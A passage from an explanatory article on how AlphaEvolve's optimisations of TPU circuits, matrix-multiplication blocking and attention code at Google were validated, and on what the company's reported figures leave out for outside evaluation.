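| Arithmetic circuit for a TPU | Chip designers validated the change | Fewer unnecessary bits |
| Dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks | The rule chose only block sizes, so the product stayed the same | 23% faster on average |
| Compiled code for attention, a central step in language models | Random tests during the search, then human experts for all inputs | 32% faster |

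AlphaEvolve rewrote a circuit's description to reduce its area and power use without changing its function. The description was in Verilog, the standard language of chip design, so the designers could read it directly. Standard design software later found the same improvement independently, which is further evidence that the change was correct. The chip would therefore have had the improvement anyway, and the benefit of using AlphaEvolve was finding it earlier.

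For the matrix rule, the engineers collected the sizes of real multiplications and used half in the search and half for testing. The rule made this type of multiplication 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The two gains are consistent if this type of multiplication takes about a twentieth of the training time, because making a twentieth of the work 23% faster saves about 1% overall.

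The attention code needed the most careful check because AlphaEvolve edited its instructions directly. Random inputs tested the code quickly during the search but could have missed rare errors. Experts confirmed that the code was correct for all inputs, which removed that risk unless they made a mistake. The strict check on the best results of a mathematical search serves the same purpose.

### What a company's own figures can show

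Measurements taken after deployment are strong evidence in one respect, because they cover real jobs on production machines. Google also has a financial reason to drop a rule that wastes capacity. But its figures for AlphaEvolve leave out much of what an outsider would need to verify them.

Novikov and colleagues report that measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't say how uncertain the 0.7% average is or, more importantly, how the engineers compared the new rule with the old one. The amount of stranded capacity also depends on which jobs arrive and which machines Google buys, and both change from month to month. Running the old rule in some data centres and the new one in others at the same time would separate the new rule's effect from these changes.

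The number of failures is also missing. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, finds the production gains impressive but says the AlphaEvolve paper gives too little information to evaluate them. Davis asks the developers to publish the number of attempts, the human time and the computing power behind both the successes and the failures. Without these, readers can see that AlphaEvolve sometimes finds a useful rule, but can't estimate how often it would do so on a new problem or how much time and computing power the search would take.

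More evidence may come from other users of AlphaEvolve, which Google released to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026) describes early users in logistics, chip design, genomics and finance, among other fields. Each customer defines its own evaluator and is responsible for its quality. Borg's engineers could rely on existing software to exclude machines that couldn't run a job, but a company that lets AlphaEvolve rewrite its whole delivery planner has to build that protection itself.
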